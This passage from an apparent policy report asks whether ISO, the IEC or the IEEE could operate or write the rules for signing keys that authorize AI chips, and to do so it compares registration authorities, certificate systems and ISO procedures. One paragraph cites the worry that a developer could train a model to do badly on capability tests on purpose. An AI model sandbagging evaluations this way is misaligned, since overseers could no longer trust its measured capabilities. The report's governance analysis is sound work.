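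A committee drawn mainly from the IEEE groups that use these numbers oversees the authority. IEEE's *Mission Statement* tasks the committee with considering the long-term interests of the standards' ultimate users. Its members are suited to deciding whether the world is running out of addresses but would have no particular qualification for judging the dangers of an AI system.

### Company codes that lapse

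The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company in financial transactions. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which firms were exposed to one another, so they wanted a standard identifier. ISO wrote the standard, ISO 17442, but the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, set up the operator, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), in 2014. GLEIF accredits the organizations that issue the codes, and a committee of public authorities oversees GLEIF.

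LEIs resemble expiring chip licences, because a company has to renew its code every year by paying a fee and confirming its details. If it does not, the public database marks the code as lapsed, which probably happens to around a third of codes. The consequences are usually mild, since a lapsed code still identifies the company. Whether a regulator accepts a lapsed code depends on the rule. European derivatives rules, for instance, require a current code from the firm reporting a trade but allow a lapsed one for the other party.

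Companies let their LEIs lapse because they forget, no longer need them or do not want to pay. AI companies would be far more careful about chips worth billions of dollars, but the LEI's lapse rate shows that many permissions can expire without any misconduct. An operator would need to send warnings and allow a grace period before a chip stopped. Under Buterin's scheme, the grace period would also delay a deliberate pause.

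GLEIF's authority comes from governments. ISO supplied the format of the code, and regulators made companies use it.

### Payment messages

SWIFT operates the register for ISO 20022, a standard for financial messages such as payment instructions between banks. It checks that new messages follow the technical rules and publishes them. A Registration Management Group, whose members come from national standards bodies and financial organizations, decides whether a proposed message has a good enough business case. Specialists in areas such as payments and securities then review the finished design. A proposer who disagrees with SWIFT or the specialists can appeal to the Registration Management Group.

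An operator appointed by a standards body is the most useful organizational model for a chip scheme, because the operator handles the technical work, experts make the judgements, and users can appeal. The appeals process would be difficult to copy under the 2026 directives, which bar a committee from hearing disputes between an operator and its users, so a chip scheme would probably need a separate appeal body.

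The experts who review additions to ISO 20022 can refuse a new type of message, but they cannot stop a bank from sending payments. SWIFT can disconnect a bank from SWIFT's network, but that power does not come from ISO. In March 2022 the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks, and SWIFT, which is subject to Belgian and EU law, complied. An operator with an authorization key would be subject to similar orders from its own government, whatever its contract with ISO required.

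### Electric-car charging

None of these operators needs a secret key to hand out codes, but some standards depend on secret keys. ISO 15118 covers communication between electric cars and charging stations. Its Plug & Charge feature lets a driver plug in and leave while the station identifies the car and bills the driver's account.

The car and the station identify each other with certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular station, car or contract. An authority signs each certificate, a higher authority certifies the first, and the chain ends at a root key that the equipment trusts from the start. Whoever runs the root key decides which authorities below it to certify and can revoke their certificates. Those authorities can refuse or revoke the certificates of individual stations, cars or contracts.

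ISO 15118 specified the certificates but not who would run the root. Hubject, a Berlin company, set one up. Its shareholders included BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen, Bosch, Siemens and the energy company EnBW. Hubject already ran a platform through which drivers could use other companies' charging stations, so it had contracts with many of the firms that needed certificates, and its owners made many of the cars. This is probably why its root became the most widely used in Europe and North America. Other companies later set up their own roots, and the American engineering association SAE organized an industry project on common trust rules.

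The industry therefore ended up with a system whose operator was owned by companies that used it, and debates about neutrality began after the system was running. The same could happen with AI chips. If ISO published a standard for the lock without appointing an operator, the job would probably go to whoever was ready first. Chip manufacturers would have a head start, since Nvidia already puts keys into its H100 processors.

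Certificate expiry often makes revocation unnecessary in this system. Under the 2014 edition of the communication standard, a charging station's certificate lasts only two or three months, so a station that can no longer obtain a new one soon loses the feature. There appears to be no public count of revocations. A driver whose certificate fails can still pay by card or phone app, so a mistake is only an inconvenience. The owner of a locked AI chip would have no such alternative unless the designers guaranteed a baseline of use, as Petrie and colleagues propose.

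### Vehicle radio certificates

IEEE 1609.2 covers messages that are more dangerous to forge. Some vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio several times a second so that nearby vehicles can avoid a collision. A false message could make a driver brake on a motorway, so the standard has vehicles sign their messages and receivers check the certificate behind each signature.

A companion standard, IEEE 1609.2.1, describes the system that issues the certificates. A diagram in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Part 1 of 2* divides the system into more than a dozen functions. One of them, the Misbehavior Authority, deals with vehicles that send false messages, whether because of a faulty sensor or an attack. In the American design, revocation works roughly as follows:

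1. Vehicles report suspicious messages to the Misbehavior Authority, which investigates them.
2. If it concludes that a vehicle is misbehaving, it asks other parts of the system for the information that links the vehicle's certificates. Vehicles switch between many certificates so that nobody can follow them, and the design prevents any one office from making the link alone.
3. The system publishes a signed revocation list, and other vehicles ignore messages from anything on it.
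4. The system also stops issuing new certificates to the revoked vehicle.

A revoked vehicle can still drive, and the only change is that others no longer accept its messages. Few vehicles use the system so far, and there appears to be no public record of how often it revokes one.

The Misbehavior Authority has more discretion than any of the other operators because it must decide whether reports from strangers establish misconduct. Revoking a vehicle takes the cooperation of several offices, so the system also shows how power can be divided. But the Authority judges one device at a time, using physical evidence. A car that reports being in two places at once is clearly sending false data, but there is no comparably simple sign that AI development everywhere has become too dangerous.

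A separate group, the Electors, controls which root authorities the vehicles trust. According to IEEE's *CtlSeriesId*, an organization called an SCMS Manager keeps a list of trusted roots and appoints the Electors, who each sign it. A new list is valid only if a quorum of Electors has signed it. Each list also names the Electors and sets the quorum for the next one, so the manager can replace an Elector without recalling any vehicles.

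The IEEE assigns each manager's series of lists a unique number for $745. It does not choose the Electors or the roots. At its last update, the IEEE's public register listed two managers, SCMS Manager LLC and the security firm Microsec.

Leaving the choice to industry has not produced one accepted authority in North America. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a report by a car and telecommunications industry association, found no commonly accepted certificate policy in the United States or Canada. Several organizations had written their own, and the Canadian government had sponsored a model policy but not made it law. If two cars had certificates from providers that did not trust each other's roots, neither car could rely on the other's messages. The association had reason to emphasize the problem because it was promoting its own draft policy, but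 it conceded that commercial incentives had not been enough. The European Union avoided this problem because the European Commission took charge and published a common policy.

Standards bodies did not appoint the organizations that hold the keys for car charging or vehicle radio. Carmakers and energy companies backed the dominant operator in car charging, and a private manager or the European Commission took charge in vehicle radio. ISO's rules for registration authorities could probably accommodate an operator that holds a key, but neither case is a precedent for a standards body appointing one.

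### Why a pause is different

Each of these operators checks a single applicant or device at a time. The IEEE checks whether a company has used up its addresses, and GLEIF's issuers check whether a company's details are current. An operator's mistake affects one party, which can usually reapply. Operators can be neutral because they apply the same rules to everyone and have little discretion.

For a soft pause, the signer has no applicant to assess and must decide whether AI development anywhere in the world has become dangerous enough to stop nearly all of it, on evidence that will probably be incomplete and disputed. If an operator made that decision, governments would care a great deal about who ran it and would compete over the committee's public call for candidates. A committee could try to reduce the decision to written criteria that an operator can check, but writing them is a separate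 and difficult job.

Offline licensing suits an operator better. A developer applies for a licence, and the operator checks whether the developer has passed the required audit and whether its chips are where they should be. This is close to what registration authorities already do, if somebody else sets the compute budgets and carries out the audits.

### What an operator could do for AI chips

An operator could take on most of the work of chip authorization without deciding whether to pause:

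| Task | What the operator would do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling chips | Record the identifier and public key of each chip when it leaves the factory | IEEE address blocks |
| Publishing signatures | Sign the weekly message on instruction and post it where anyone can fetch it | Electors signing a trust list |
| Keeping logs | Publish every signature, late signature and instruction it receives | GLEIF's public database |
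| Renewing licences | Check each application against fixed criteria | Yearly LEI renewal |
| Excluding single chips | Refuse licences for stolen or altered chips | The vehicle Misbehavior Authority |
| Ordering a pause | Nothing, except carry out the order | None |

The list depends on which scheme governments choose. Buterin's chips need only the signers' public keys, so his scheme could work without enrolment, though a register would help inspectors find altered chips. Only offline licensing makes it possible to exclude individual chips.

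The operator's instructions would matter as much as its technical skills, because whoever orders a pause, such as a panel of experts or a group of governments, will sometimes fail to agree. If the contract told the operator to sign every week unless ordered to stop, a deadlock would leave AI development running. If it told the operator to sign only with approval, a deadlock would shut down most of the world's AI hardware. The first rule seems more likely to win acceptance because it makes accidental pauses rarer, but it would weaken the scheme in a crisis where experts disagree. The standards committee would in effect choose between these rules when it wrote the operator's duties.

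A standards body could borrow the idea of Electors and divide its key among five organizations in different countries, any three of which could sign together. With a threshold signature, the chip would still receive one ordinary signature and need only one public key. If each organization accidentally missed one week in a hundred, independently of the others, a single operator with that record would miss at least one week in about 41 percent of years, while at least three of the five would miss the same week only about once in 2,000 years. A software fault that affected all five would make the second estimate far too optimistic, so they should not all run the same system.

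Dividing the key would also limit political pressure, because no single government could force or block a signature by giving orders to the organization on its territory. A thief would have to steal three shares. ISO's rules are written for a single operator per standard, so the committee would have to appoint a consortium or persuade the technical management board to allow an exception.

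## The case for writing the criteria while others decide

An operator that signs on instruction needs someone to write the instructions. ISO, the IEC or the IEEE could do that in a standard covering how a signer guards its key, what it checks before signing and what it records afterwards. A treaty body, a group of governments or a panel of experts would decide whether AI work could continue.

Standards bodies already work this way in cryptography, where ISO helps write the criteria but has no part in deciding whether a product passes. ISO/IEC 19790 lists security requirements for cryptographic modules, the devices that store secret keys and sign with them. The American and Canadian governments run a joint programme that uses these requirements with some changes. Private laboratories test each product, and officials review the results and issue a certificate. US agencies must use certified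 modules to protect sensitive data.

Writing criteria is much less demanding for a standards body than holding a key, because no committee would have to judge an emergency. The case for it depends on how much of a signer's job can be specified in written requirements, and on whether a consensus procedure is the right way to write them.

### Fifty interviews about AI standards

The best evidence for keeping standards bodies to a limited role comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi. They interviewed 50 people with experience of AI standards, including people who write standards in the traditional bodies, people in competing organizations such as industry consortia, and people in governments and companies who use the standards. They wanted a mix because insiders know the procedures best but also have an interest in their own institution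 doing the work. One interviewee complained that some standards-makers treat every problem as a nail for ISO to hammer.

The interviews concentrated on bias in large language models, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that their findings hold for every AI issue. Chatbot bias is a very different problem from a global shutdown. But as with fairness, people would disagree about when to withhold signatures, their answers would depend on their values, and the technology would keep changing.

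Interviewees generally thought international standards could help, and credited ISO, the IEC and the ITU with good reputations and robust procedures. They described four obstacles:

1. **Adoption.** Few companies use the international AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, is an exception. Consortia and government institutes publish documents that do a similar job, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice.
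2. **Values.** Committees have to argue on technical grounds, which works badly for fairness. An ISO/IEC report on bias treats it as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal with fairness directly. One interviewee gave the example of the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is less than 80 percent of the most favoured group's. A standard built on that rule would be illegal to apply in the United Kingdom.
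3. **Participation.** Civil society groups, small companies and countries in the Global South take little part because of the cost. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent too.
4. **Speed and complexity.** Engineers have established ways to reduce bias in a system that sorts job applicants, but a language model produces open-ended text and its developer updates it often. There is little agreement yet on what to standardize, and a standard takes 18 to 36 months to write.

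Disagreement over values is the obstacle that matters most for an authorization key. If committees could not agree on what makes a hiring tool fair, they would probably find it harder to agree on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

Roberts and Ziosi respond by separating standards, which give guidance on rules and processes, from specifications, which set detailed technical requirements. For a shipping container, one document can do both jobs, because a manufacturer needs only the dimensions and the required strength. For AI, a standard might require a developer to evaluate its models, but someone else would have to supply the tests. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, already does some of this by publishing performance and safety benchmarks.

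They considered letting newer organizations replace ISO, or having ISO use its fast-track procedures more. They rejected faster procedures because these would weaken the consensus that gives ISO its standing and would still be slower than a consortium. They recommend that standards bodies handle well-understood, "trailing-edge" problems, mostly through standards for processes and management, and that "leading-edge" problems go to consortia and AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. They think ISO has been moving in this direction since the 1990s. MLCommons has a formal link with SC 42, but relations between the standards bodies and the safety institutes appeared weak.

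On this advice, ISO would write the part of a signing rule that covers protecting the keys, which is trailing-edge because banks and certificate authorities have protected signing keys for decades. It would leave out the test for whether an AI system is close to causing a catastrophe, which is about as leading-edge as anything in the field.

### Who checks compliance with an ISO standard

ISO does not certify anyone or issue certificates, and does not let companies use its logo to advertise one. It doesn't approve the certifiers either, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*. For AI management, the work is divided like this:

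1. ISO and the IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, which lists what an organization's AI management system must include.
2. A company sets up such a system and hires a certification body, usually a private auditing firm, to check it.
3. The certification body follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI.
4. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or CNAS in China, checks that the certification body is competent.
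5. An international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation, brings the accreditation bodies together under a common framework.

SC 42 wrote both AI standards in this chain. ISO (2025) explains that the second exists because auditors need specialized knowledge to judge how a company handles AI risks. Its public contents page (ISO, 2025) lists clauses on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, audit time, the certification decision, suspension, withdrawal and appeals, all of which the certification body handles. If that body suspends a company's certificate, the company appeals to the same body, and SC 42 is not involved.

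This arrangement would let ISO contribute to chip authorization while staying out of the disputes, but it has two weaknesses that a chip scheme would have to fix. The first is that accreditation is optional. ISO's *How to become a certification body* lets each certifier decide whether to seek it, so a signing rule would have to accept certificates only from accredited bodies.

The other weakness is that the rules for auditors can come long after the standard itself. ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 and the rules for its auditors in July 2025, 19 months later. When the American AI company Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, certifiers had general rules to follow but none specific to AI. Quinn reported in the trade press that the British Standards Institution presented the auditors' standard as a way to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors. Such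 a gap does little harm when the certificate is voluntary, but signers could not rely on the audits until the rules were published.

Under offline licensing, an operator could renew a developer's licence only while the developer held a valid certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be a poor choice because it covers how a company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. A certificate for each model would be more relevant, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted it would stay valid for long, because developers keep changing their models.

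Certifiers would also have much more power. Today a company that loses its certificate loses some customers. If a licence depended on the certificate, a private auditor could shut down a data centre by suspending its certificate, and the data centre's owner would normally be paying that auditor. Governments would have to decide whether to leave shutdowns to an auditing firm.

The IEEE is more involved in certification than ISO. Its CertifAIEd programme assesses the ethics of autonomous systems, and the IEEE puts its own mark on products that pass. It also authorizes the assessors, issuing them certificates that last two years. The IEEE writes the criteria, chooses the people who apply them and owns the mark. It could replace a bad assessor more directly than ISO could, and it has practical experience of certification that ISO lacks. But companies would have more reason to blame the IEEE for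 a decision they disliked, and a government that wanted to influence the result would have only one organization to approach.

### A draft signing rule

Suppose that governments had agreed on a chip scheme and asked ISO and the IEC to write a standard for the signers. A first draft might contain these clauses:

1. **Key protection.** The signer shall generate its private key inside a cryptographic module that meets the highest level of ISO/IEC 19790. The key shall never leave the module unencrypted.
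2. **Chip identity.** Each chip shall contain a security component that conforms to ISO/IEC 11889 or is equally secure. The chip shall prove its identity and its firmware version on request.
3. **Compute metering.** Where a licence limits the amount of computation, the chip shall count clock cycles with an error of no more than 1 percent.
4. **Log.** The signer shall publish a record of every signature, refusal and instruction within one hour, in a form that exposes any later change.
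5. **Signing ceremony.** At least three authorized officers from different countries shall take part in each signing. The signer shall publish a recording.
6. **Withholding.** The signer shall withhold its signature when the risk from AI development is too high.

An auditor could check every clause except the one on withholding. Standards bodies have already done much of the work for some of them:

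| Clause | Closest existing document | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Key protection | ISO/IEC 19790, with test methods in ISO/IEC 24759 | A way to replace a lost key on every chip |
| Chip identity | ISO/IEC 11889 | A version designed for AI processors |
| Compute metering | None found | The unit, the limits on error and a test method |
| Log | An IETF design for logs of website certificates | A format for authorizations |
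| Signing ceremony | ISO/IEC 27099, on managing digital certificates | Rules for signing every week across several countries |
| Withholding | None | A way to judge the risk |

Key protection is the easiest clause to write, because ISO/IEC 19790 already defines four security levels. A module at the highest level must detect attempts to open it from any side and erase its keys. It must also protect itself against extreme temperatures and voltages, which attackers use to make hardware leak secrets.

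ISO/IEC 11889 describes the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip found in most business computers. It stores keys and records measurements of the software loaded at startup, so that the computer can later prove what it was running. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, wrote the specification, and ISO and the IEC adopted it, which is a good example of the partnership that Roberts and Ziosi recommend. But the module is designed to protect a whole computer, whereas a chip lock would have to sit inside the AI processor or in a sealed enclosure with it.

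The best model for a signing ceremony comes from the internet's naming system. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, holds a ceremony about four times a year to use the master key that protects the top level of that system. Volunteers from several countries must be present to unlock the equipment, and anyone can watch online. In February 2020, staff could not open a safe and postponed the ceremony for a few days. This did no harm because ICANN signs well ahead of time. A signer with a weekly deadline would have much less room for delay, and 52 ceremonies a year would be a lot to ask of volunteers. The signer could instead hold one ceremony a month and release a signature each week, provided the standard also covered who guarded the unreleased signatures.

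Metering would need the most new technical work. Even with clock cycles as the unit, a standard would have to specify how accurate the count must be. The draft's limit of 1 percent for each chip isn't enough. If 100,000 chips had random errors of about 1 percent, the errors would mostly cancel out, and the total would be wrong by only about 0.003 percent (1 percent divided by √100,000). But if a design fault made every chip undercount by 1 percent, the owner would get the equivalent of 1,000 chips running outside the licence. The standard would therefore need a much stricter limit on a batch's average error than on a single chip's error.

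### What the existing hardware standards cover

The most useful inventory is in Ruiloba Portilla's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (2025), which examines whether standards could support checks on how people use AI hardware. He compiled 84 standards and specifications from 19 organizations. ISO and the IEC published 11 of them, and the IEEE published one. GlobalPlatform, an industry association, published the most, with 17, followed by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical rules, with 16. He did the work as a student with a mentor, and used AI tools to find the standards and rate their relevance, with a person checking the results. The counts are therefore rough, and he may have missed relevant documents.

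Attestation is the best-covered subject. In attestation, a chip signs a report of the software it is running so that someone elsewhere can check it. Ruiloba Portilla found 17 standards for this and rated nearly all of them highly relevant. However, Intel, AMD and Arm each have their own approach, and no single protocol works across all three. An inspector in a data centre with mixed hardware would therefore have to trust several systems.

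The larger problem is that most of these standards were written for other equipment. Only 12 of the 84 apply to graphics processors, which do most AI work. The field developed to protect phones and ordinary servers, and Ruiloba Portilla concluded that its existing standards could not simply be extended to AI processors. He expects that early schemes might have to start by checking the ordinary processors that manage an AI cluster and leave the AI chips for later.

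He found no standard for producing tamper-evident activity logs inside a secure part of a processor, or for sampling a developer's workloads and rerunning them to check that the developer had described them honestly. None of his categories covers compute metering, although two of the standards deal with key management.

The gap in logging is probably smaller than his list suggests. In 2013 the IETF published a design for public logs of website certificates, which browsers now use. It relies on a Merkle tree, in which software computes a short fingerprint of each entry and then combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. Changing any entry changes the final fingerprint, so anyone who kept the old one can detect the change. A weekly authorization scheme would add very few entries, and engineers could probably adapt the design without much trouble.

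The missing parts are more serious under licensing. A licence for a training run is only as good as the meter on the chip and the evidence about what the developer ran, and Ruiloba Portilla found the least in those two areas. Buterin's weekly signature needs neither, so a standards body could finish most of a rule for it much sooner.

### "The risk is too high"

The clause on withholding authorization matters most in an emergency, and standards bodies have no method for writing it. Under ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard, which SC 42's guidance on AI risk follows, each organization decides for itself how much risk to accept. That is reasonable for a company, but it would leave the signers of a global scheme with no test for deciding when to withhold it.

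Some standards do set numerical limits on dangerous failures. IEC 61508, on the safety of electronic control systems, defines levels of reliability, and the strictest level for equipment in continuous use requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate such rates because they have long records of how relays, valves and sensors fail, but there are no comparable records of AI catastrophes. The standard also leaves users to work out which level their equipment needs.

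Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not determine when to withhold authorization. Suppose everyone agreed on the probability *p* that another week of AI work would cause a catastrophe that a pause would prevent. If the pause costs *C* a week and the catastrophe would cost *H*, a signer that simply compares expected costs should withhold authorization when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If a week's pause costs $20 billion and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, that threshold is 0.2 percent. For a government that put the harm at $1,000 trillion because it was considering human extinction, the threshold would be 0.002 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that two governments with the same evidence could choose thresholds that differ by a factor of 100.

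A committee could try to avoid the judgement by choosing a measurable criterion, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, but such limits can quickly go out of date, as Mueller and Yoo (2025) describe in *Taking Standards Seriously*. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied above 10^26. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched leading Western ones with much less training computation. Developers have also learned to improve results by using more computation when a model answers, which a limit on training misses. Mueller and Yoo use these cases to argue against government regulation, but a number in an ISO standard would go out of date just as fast.

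Tests of what a model can do would track the danger more closely. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could refuse to continue training a model once it exceeded a set score, but they also give strong reasons not to rely on this yet. A developer could train a model to do badly on the test on purpose, and they call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Nobody is likely to be able to list every dangerous capability in advance, either.

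Designers of chip locks have responded by allowing the rules to be changed later. At an ITU event, the non-profit Atlas Computing presented hardware whose rules governments could update through a secure channel without replacing the chips. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* says the design is flexible because it is not yet clear which rules will be appropriate.

The clause would therefore have to name a decision-maker:

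> The signer shall withhold its signature when the panel listed in Annex A instructs it to do so in writing.

A standards committee could surround that sentence with rules for how the panel sends an instruction and how the signer confirms that it is genuine. It could set a deadline, and a default for weeks when no instruction arrives. It could also design a common form for reporting incidents, so that laboratories in different countries send the panel comparable evidence. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* treats incident response plans as suitable for the United States and China to standardize together, but would leave safety thresholds for advanced AI to a group of like-minded countries, because thresholds reflect how much risk a country is willing to take.

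That division makes sense for ordinary safety rules, which each group of countries can apply at home, but it is awkward for a lock on all the world's AI chips. China would have little reason to accept a threshold that the United States and its allies had written without it, so the panel in Annex A would need Chinese members and would face the disagreement that the committee had avoided.

### Faster authors

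Other organizations might write the criteria sooner. Roberts and Ziosi name the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, along with MLCommons and the government safety institutes. Their interviewees described these groups as more agile than the traditional standards bodies and closer to the companies that build advanced AI. Some of the groups' guidance, benchmarks and technical reports already function much like standards. NIST, the American government's standards agency, has also started writing "zero drafts", early versions that it develops with outside contributors and then offers to the formal committees. The evidence that these groups are faster is mostly interviewees' opinion, and some interviewees work for competitors of ISO, but nobody seems to dispute the claim.

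ISO has lost a similar contest before. From the late 1970s it developed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of rules for connecting computer networks. Many governments supported it, and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy compatible equipment. Mueller and Yoo explain that ISO planned the whole design before engineers knew what networks would need, and produced something too complicated to be practical. The IETF approved rules only after people had built working versions and shown that they worked. By the mid-1990s networks were using the IETF's rules, which the internet still uses, and the US government had dropped its requirement.

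Mueller and Yoo generally favour voluntary standards for governing AI, so they have no reason to exaggerate this failure. They conclude that a premature standard can either fail to gain users or give a false impression of safety. They also acknowledge that waiting leaves the public exposed to the danger.

Ansari found no working prototype of a chip lock that needs several signatures, so a committee that wrote the whole rule now would repeat ISO's mistake. It would be better to begin with key protection and logs, which engineers understand, and wait for a trial on real hardware before setting the rules for metering. The trial might use a few thousand chips that owners volunteer, and the signers could deliberately skip a week of signing to see what happens.

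But none of the faster groups is an obvious replacement for ISO. The Frontier Model Forum's members are among the companies that a pause would stop. The safety institutes belong to governments, and their network is mostly American allies. MLCommons tests models and would have no special knowledge of how to protect a key. A government that distrusted all of them could still take part in SC 42 on equal terms.

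### Why safety rules need outside pressure

Supporters of the traditional bodies also have a reply to the OSI story. Networks needed common rules to work at all, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt whichever rules succeeded. Roberts and Ziosi point out that safety standards instead address harm that one party's conduct does to others. A company that follows a strict safety standard pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. They conclude that consortia have weaker incentives to write robust safety rules without outside pressure, and that the traditional bodies can help supply that pressure because governments already use their standards and certifiers audit against them.

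A chip lock has features of both problems. If one signature is to unlock every chip, Nvidia, AMD and Huawei have to build their locks to the same message format, just as computers on a network need a common protocol. But customers would be paying for a feature that can turn off their own hardware, and would presumably prefer chips without it. So although market demand produced common internet rules, it would probably never produce a common lock.

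Mueller and Yoo are more optimistic about companies' incentives. They argue that a company that chose a weak industry standard when a stricter and more inclusive one was available would risk a public backlash and then regulation. That risk may persuade a company to get a management certificate, which is fairly cheap and attracts customers, but it seems much too weak to persuade one to accept a lock that could idle billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Mueller and Yoo also observe that AI systems can work well under different rules in different countries, so developers feel less pressure to agree than network operators did.

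The argument about incentives shows that someone has to apply pressure, but not that ISO should write the rule. ISO can't make chip manufacturers adopt a lock, so it would depend on governments to require one, and they could cite a document from NIST or the safety institutes instead. The advantage of ISO and the IEC is that rival governments would have had a vote on the text, and that auditors and accreditation bodies in many countries already know how to work with their standards.

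The two approaches can be combined, as they were for the Trusted Platform Module. A consortium or a group of safety institutes could write and test the detailed specifications. ISO and the IEC could then adopt them through the procedure for publicly available specifications, which lets an outside organization submit its own text for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this route gives committees less chance to scrutinize the text, making it easier for companies to capture the result.

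A signing standard could also refer to an outside test without adopting it, citing either a fixed edition or whichever edition is the latest. Citing the latest edition would keep the test up to date without a new ballot, but it would let the organization that maintains the test change the rule for everyone. If that organization were the British or American safety institute, China would probably insist on a fixed edition, and each update would have to go back to the committee.

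## Whether a consensus procedure can decide in time

Under Buterin's scheme a signer would have seven days for each decision. The main ballot on a draft ISO/IEC standard lasts 12 weeks, and a project may run for 36 months. These timetables are meant for writing documents, and a yes-or-no decision about a signature would need less time. But the slow procedure also gives rival countries a fair say, which is the main reason to consider a standards body. A standards body could cut only a little of the procedure to meet a weekly deadline without losing that advantage.

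### From proposal to published standard

A new edition of the ISO/IEC Directives came into force on 5 October 2026. ISO/IEC take a standard through these stages:

| Stage | Time allowed | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12-week ballot, or 8 weeks if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and enough members willing to send experts (five in a committee as large as SC 42) |
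| Working draft | No fixed time | Agreement in the working group |
| Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for comments, repeated if necessary | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry draft | 12-week ballot | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | 6-week ballot | The same majorities as for the enquiry draft |
| Publication | Up to 6 weeks | No further vote |

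If every stage succeeded at the first attempt, members would spend at least 34 weeks voting and commenting (8 + 8 + 12 + 6), not counting time for writing. The chair may skip the committee draft, and a draft that passes the enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication. With both shortcuts, the ballots would take 20 weeks.

The limit on negative votes is the harder condition to meet. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted on an enquiry draft and no other country did, 13 votes against would defeat it. A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. That rule keeps political objections out of a vote on a vocabulary, but it would be hard to apply to a vote on whether AI had become too dangerous, because much of the disagreement would not be technical.

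ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". When a member keeps objecting, the committee's leaders decide whether the objection comes from such a part. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail they may record the objection and proceed. When they are unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote can settle it. Objectors therefore get time and a hearing but cannot veto a decision, and a weekly deadline would remove most of that time.

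A national body that disagrees with a decision has eight weeks to appeal. An appeal against SC 42 goes to its parent committee, JTC 1, then to the technical management board and finally to the council board. The fixed deadlines add up to 44 weeks, not counting the time JTC 1 and the management board would take to decide. Members may appeal against inaction as well as action, including on safety grounds, so a country could appeal a committee's failure to withhold a signature. During an ordinary appeal, work on the draft continues up to the final ballot, but AI hardware would either run or stand idle until the appeal ended.

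### Deadlines that cancel projects

Until October 2026, ISO committees chose a development track of 18, 24 or 36 months for each project. Even routine subjects could be put on the longest one. ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists two proposals from February, on the quality of vein images and fingermark images, that JTC 1 put on the 36-month track.

ISO (2026) replaced the tracks with a single limit. A project must reach its final ballot within 36 months, and the enquiry stage at least six months before that, or the central office cancels it. International Standards and their amendments can get one extension of up to 12 months. The old maximum was nine months, according to *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*, a presentation by 濱岡 (2026), a Japanese member of the team that maintains the rulebook. Preliminary projects, in which a committee explores an idea before proposing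 a standard, have a separate limit of 24 months. An idea that used both limits and the full extension could therefore spend six years in the system.

The new limit may speed up committees that were merely slow, but it could also help members who want a project to fail. ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a July 2026 blog post by a long-time member of the security committee SC 27, warns that national bodies could deliberately raise contentious side issues until a project ran out of time. The writer calls the view personal and "somewhat cynical", and the rule is too new for anyone to have tested it. If a signer withheld authorization by default, the same tactic would let members stop the world's AI hardware.

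### Shorter routes

ISO and the IEC have faster routes for some purposes:

| Route | Steps with a fixed length | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting an outside organization's document as a standard | 4-week vote to begin, then the 12-week enquiry | 16 weeks |
| Publicly available specification | 8-week ballot | 8 weeks |
| Consent by silence | 4 weeks for objections | 4 weeks |

The adoption process replaced ISO's fast-track procedure and the separate JTC 1 route that consortia used for their specifications. It suits a finished document that nobody wants to change. If technical comments from the enquiry require immediate changes, the committee must either end the adoption or send the text through the ordinary stages.

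A committee may publish a publicly available specification when there is "an urgent market need". A simple majority of the participating members that vote can approve it. If an outside organization has already published the text, the chair alone can start the ballot. The specification lasts at most six years and must not conflict with an existing International Standard. A publicly available specification is the quickest way to issue a document containing requirements, and it would suit a first version of the rules for protecting signing keys.

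Consent by silence is for questions that the committee's leaders expect to be uncontroversial. They circulate the question for four weeks and treat it as approved if nobody objects. A single objection from a participating member forces a vote. The method might work for routine signatures if members approved several weeks of them at once, but it would fail as soon as one country objected, whether or not its concern was sincere.

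The most useful provision for a chip scheme may be the maintenance agency, a small group that updates a standard that needs frequent changes. The technical management board appoints the agency's members and can authorize it to update the text. The agency could add a new test for dangerous capabilities to a signing standard much faster than a full committee could. But it would have authority only over the wording of the standard, so somebody else would still have to decide each week whether the test had been met.

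### The IEEE's calendar

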